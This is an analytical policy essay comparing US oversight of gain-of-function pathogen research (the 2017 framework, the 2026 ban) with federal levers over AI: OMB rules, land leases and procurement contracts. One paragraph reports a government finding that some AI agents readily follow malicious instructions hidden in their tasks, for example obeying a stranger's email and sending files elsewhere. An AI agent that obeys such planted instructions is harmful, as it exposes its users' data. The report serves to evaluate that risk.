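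On 17 October 2014 the U.S. government paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. It acknowledged that such studies help officials judge which new viruses could cause a pandemic (U.S. Government, 2014). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, identified 21 affected projects. The government planned a one-year review, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), but the pause lasted until 2017.

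NIH gave a small consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, a $1.1 million contract to assess the risks and benefits, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. A federal advisory committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), was to use the results. NSABB (2016) explains that the board first advised on the study's design and that NIH followed this advice in supervising Gryphon. Gryphon was therefore writing for a committee that was waiting for its report and had to make recommendations, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment often had no such reader. But the arrangement also put NIH, a major funder of the research, in charge of the firm assessing it.

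Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, describes Gryphon's eight-month study of accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits. Gryphon compared work on modified viruses with work on natural strains. It could give the risk of accidents only in relative terms, because basic data on how often laboratories have accidents did not exist. If such a study found that an accident with a modified virus would be ten times as harmful as one with the natural strain, a laboratory would know to take more care with the modified virus. But a funder still couldn't tell whether to support the work, because a tenfold increase may be acceptable if the original risk is negligible but not if it is serious.

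In May 2016 the board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. It recommended that experts from several fields review any project that could produce a highly contagious and highly virulent pathogen, before an agency decided whether to fund the project. It also asked the government to consider ways to oversee privately funded research of this kind. The government adopted this review process in 2017. A decade after the board's report, the government still said it would need a new statute to stop everyone in the country from doing dangerous experiments.

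### Four projects in nearly eight years

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, wrote the 2017 framework. An agency such as NIH first decided whether a proposal was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. If so, it referred the proposal to a departmental group, which checked, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The group then gave advice, which the agency could reject.

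NIH had referred three proposals by September 2022 and four by July 2025. The first three all came from one of its institutes, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). Two of those were bird flu projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted, so in nearly five years NIH had referred only one new proposal under the framework. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that NIH was supporting roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving pathogens and toxins listed as especially dangerous. Most of these probably involved no attempt to make a pathogen more dangerous, but the gap between their number and the four referrals is still large.

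Part of the explanation is the definition, which covered only pathogens likely both to spread widely and to cause serious illness or death. An experiment that made a mild virus extremely contagious would not have qualified unless the result was also likely to be virulent. The framework excluded natural pathogens, surveillance and vaccine development. HHS also never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people could take it to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. On either reading, an experiment with a one-in-three chance of producing a pandemic virus would not have needed a review.

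The other weakness was that the group could review only what a funding agency sent it. NIH was already considering paying for the work when it made a referral, and a referral meant delay and perhaps an unwelcome answer. GAO did not accuse NIH of hiding projects. NIAID had a committee to decide on referrals and told its staff to err on the side of including a project. But if the committee wrongly decided not to refer a proposal, the departmental group could not review it.

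The low number doesn't prove that the framework failed, because NIAID's procedures let scientists drop or change the risky part of a proposal instead of going to the department, and experiments abandoned at that stage were not counted. The reviews that took place also seem to have mattered, even though the advice was not binding. Three of the four projects went ahead only after changes, and the fourth got no money.

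In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and publish more about the group, whose members HHS kept secret. Officials said the secrecy was partly for the members' safety, because staff had received threats over gain-of-function research. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, and by December 2025 it had not acted on either. Over the previous decade, agencies had implemented 49 of GAO's 58 recommendations (84 per cent) on the safety and security of pathogen research, but HHS still had no clear rule for choosing which projects to review.

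### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the White House science office combined several overlapping policies into one, due to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before the new policy would have started, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. His order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime, and NIH suspended its projects that June. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

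The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It lists seven outcomes that can make research dangerous, such as helping a microbe resist treatment, infect new species or escape detection. To count as dangerous, the research must also be capable of causing serious harm to society. No agency may fund an experiment that has a "substantial risk" of such an outcome. If an experiment only "could potentially" have one, an agency may fund it once a new independent body has reviewed it and found that it falls outside the ban.

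| Question | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review? | The funding agency refers a proposal | A scientist, university or agency identifies a proposal as potentially dangerous |
| Who must act? | The group advises and the agency decides | One government-wide body advises, and the agency may not fund dangerous work |
| By when? | GAO mentions no deadline | 90 days, "to the extent practicable" |
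| What if nobody acts? | A proposal that nobody refers goes through ordinary grant review | A proposal awaiting review gets no federal money |
| What is the sanction? | Enforcement of the grant's terms | Loss of grants, and up to five years without new ones |
| Who can appeal? | GAO mentions no appeal | The policy sets out no appeal |

The new policy addresses both reasons for the low number of reviews. It covers any biological agent, and it counts an outcome as possible if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". The experiment with a one-in-three chance would now need at least a review. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal could be dangerous, and their university must check the answer. The review body can then audit a random sample of up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. At that maximum rate, a scientist who wrongly answered no on four proposals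 would have about a 68 per cent chance of being audited at least once.

A false answer can also lead to a lawsuit. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns universities about the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from those who obtain it by deception. The policy requires grant recipients to agree that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This would make it easier to argue that a university had obtained its whole grant by deception.

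The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued guidance and set up the reviews. The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to create the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to universities. Jones Day (2026) described the policy in a newsletter on 17 November without mentioning either, so it is unclear whether scientists can yet submit a potentially dangerous project for review. Under this policy, unlike the House bill on frontier AI, a late review delays the applicant. An administration could end even the permitted research by never appointing the reviewers.

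### Arguments over the ban

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that scientists gave the policy a mixed reception, and that even some who favour tighter rules fear its vague wording will cause confusion. The line between "substantial risk" and "could potentially" is likely to cause the same trouble as "reasonably anticipated" did. Under the old framework, a scientist who misjudged a proposal might have missed a review that led only to advice, but the same mistake could now mean taking money for banned research. Some scientists will refer harmless projects to protect themselves, and others will choose a different subject.

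A footnote makes the line even harder to draw by directing readers to weigh a project's possible contribution to vaccines and treatments against its possible harm. Reviewers who follow it could decide that a very useful experiment isn't "dangerous" under the policy, and the ban would then revert to the kind of balancing that the 2017 group did.

Infectious disease experts worry that the limits will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of this research, welcomes the ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. He notes that it covers experiments like those on H5N1 and any attempt to revive the 1918 flu virus. He also supports covering uncertain cases, because no list of experiments could anticipate everything biologists might try.

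Ten years after Gryphon's study, experts still disagree about the benefits of the research. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said it had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of them thought the advances were small. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. Seven agreed that it carries risks of accident or misuse, but GAO found no outbreak in the literature it reviewed that had definitely come from the research. One expert was certain that it had caused the Covid pandemic. Given this evidence, whether to ban the research depends on how much knowledge someone would give up to avoid a small chance of a catastrophe, and another risk assessment is unlikely to settle that.

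The policy also applies to some research that the government does not fund. A university with federal life-science grants must report each year on any dangerous or potentially dangerous work it does with other funding. A company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules, although ignoring them may count against it if it later applies for a grant. Funding conditions probably can't go further than this, because even though one grant can be used to influence everything a university does, they have little effect on a laboratory that never applies.

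Research done entirely on computers remains eligible for federal money unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of foreign concerns. A scientist with a federal grant can therefore use an AI model to design a new virus, but needs a review before making it and may not make it if the work counts as dangerous. The White House science office will set up a group to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy mentions the risks of AI but does not ban its use in hazardous projects. The policy leaves a gap if the design itself is dangerous, because someone without a federal grant could use it to make the virus.

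### The AI that federal agencies use

The closest equivalent to these reviews for AI covers systems that the government itself uses. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued rules on "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency that wants to use AI to help decide who receives disability benefits, for example, must first test the system and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the expected benefits, the quality of the data and the likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone at the agency who did not develop the system must review the assessment. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it and give people a way to contest its decisions.

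If a system doesn't meet the requirements, the agency must stop using it. On paper this is among the strongest mechanisms in American AI policy, because a system must pass a check before it is used and the consequence of failing is fixed. But the agency that wants the software also assesses it. The agency even decides whether the software counts as high-impact, much as NIH decided which proposals to refer. An official can exempt a system from the rules by concluding that a caseworker makes the real decision and the software only helps.

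The rules do not apply to national security systems, and small, temporary pilots can avoid the full requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. The agency must report each waiver to OMB and publish a summary. The benefits agency might argue that switching off its software would delay thousands of payments. That could well be true, and would be more likely the longer the agency had relied on the software.

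OMB has already postponed the deadline for agencies to comply with its rules or stop using the systems concerned. The first version of the rules, from March 2024, set the deadline at 1 December 2024, unless an agency obtained more time. The 2025 version replaced it and moved the deadline to April 2026, 16 months later. OMB could change this deadline with a memorandum, whereas Congress took years to extend the one for train control.

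The main public evidence of compliance is the list of AI systems that each agency compiles and publishes every year. An entry can state that the agency has completed an impact assessment, but readers usually can't see the assessment or judge the tests behind it. A system missing from the high-impact group may be harmless, or the agency may have misclassified it. The lists are therefore weak evidence that the requirement to stop is working. An outside auditor such as GAO could check by sampling systems, reading their assessments and asking which systems agencies had switched off.

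Even perfect compliance would reveal little about the most serious dangers, because the rules concern how a system affects the people an agency deals with. A model could handle benefit claims fairly and still be able to help someone build a biological weapon.

### Federal land, loans and computing

President Biden's order of 14 January 2025 on AI infrastructure came closer to using public resources to get frontier models tested. It directed the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal sites to companies building very large AI data centres. One condition of the leases would apparently have required operators to sign an agreement with the office now called CAISI to cooperate with research and evaluations on the risks of models at the site.

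That would have made taking part in evaluations a condition of the lease, but not doing well in them. The order gave the testers no power to end the lease or stop a model's release if they found the model dangerous. The condition would still have given the testing office a right it lacks, to expect cooperation for as long as the lease lasts. After an awkward finding, a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement much more easily than it can move out of a data centre.

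President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, and no company appears to have signed a lease under it by then. His own order still offers federal land for data centres, along with loans, grants and tax incentives for qualifying projects, but it drops the requirement that companies using the data centres submit their models for evaluation. A project can qualify by its size, for example by needing more than 100 megawatts of new power or by having $500 million of committed investment.

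Requiring testing in exchange for access to public computers would be a poor substitute. The government's pilot for sharing AI computing mainly serves university researchers and small projects, while the companies that build frontier models buy or rent their own computers. The requirement would mostly burden people whose models are far less capable.

### Contracts and Chinese models

Another order of July 2025 already requires the large language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier has broken this condition, the supplier must pay to take the model out of use. The government could use the same kind of clause for safety, requiring a developer to give CAISI access to each new version, or to fix a serious weakness within 30 days, and charging the developer if it didn't.

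CAISI's tests of Chinese models show how loosely assessments and purchasing are connected at present. In September 2025, CAISI reported that AI agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. This matters to buyers because an agent that reads government email could obey a stranger's instructions to send files elsewhere. The report did not oblige any agency to stop buying or using DeepSeek's models.

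A bill now in Congress would restrict purchases without using such findings. Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk reports that it would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. These restrictions depend on the country where a model was developed, regardless of how it performs on security tests.

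Banning models by country of origin can guard against deliberately hidden flaws that testers may miss, and officials can apply the ban without waiting for CAISI to examine every new version. But the assessment then serves mostly to justify a decision that lawmakers would have made anyway. A rule that excluded any model with a serious, unfixed weakness would make more use of the testers, and it would give developers in every country a reason to fix the weaknesses that testers found.

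### How much a contract is worth

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. If Anthropic's contract paid the full $200 million in one year, it would come to about 0.3 per cent of that revenue. The share would probably be smaller, since the department may spend less or spread the money over several years.

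| Possible loss for a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 | $1 million | 0.0015% |
| A federal contract at its ceiling | $200 million | 0.3% |
| Maximum EU fine, at 3 per cent of turnover | $1.95 billion | 3% |

If a condition delayed a major release by a week, the developer could easily lose more than the contract was worth. A week's revenue at that rate is $1.25 billion, so losing even a sixth of it would mean losing more than $200 million. The developer might reasonably give up the contract instead. Anthropic's revenue kept growing during its legal fight with the Defense Department, so its other customers mattered more to it than the department did.

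The comparison understates the incentive in some ways. A developer may have contracts with many agencies, and winning a contract can reassure banks and hospitals that its product is secure. The China FIREWALL Act also shows how a purchasing rule can affect much more than direct sales to the government. If agencies could not buy any software that relied on an untested model, every software company with government customers would have a reason to avoid that model. Some would avoid it in all their products, since maintaining a separate government version is expensive. The model's developer might then lose far more than $200 million.

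The government also has to be willing to go without the product. If only two or three companies make a model good enough to defend government networks, an agency may waive the condition rather than switch to a worse model. Universities that do pathogen research are in a much weaker position than these companies. Many of their laboratories depend on federal grants, and the government can usually find another team to fund, so the threat of five years without grants is serious.

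Purchasing conditions have most effect on smaller companies. A start-up that gets $20 million of its $50 million revenue from a federal contract would lose 40 per cent of its income by refusing a test. Purchasing conditions don't affect a developer that sells only to private customers or publishes its weights for anyone to download, and they have little effect on one that keeps its best model for internal use. A condition on land or electricity might reach some of these developers, because a site with enough power for a large data centre is harder to replace than a customer. But developers can build on private land instead, as most have done so far.
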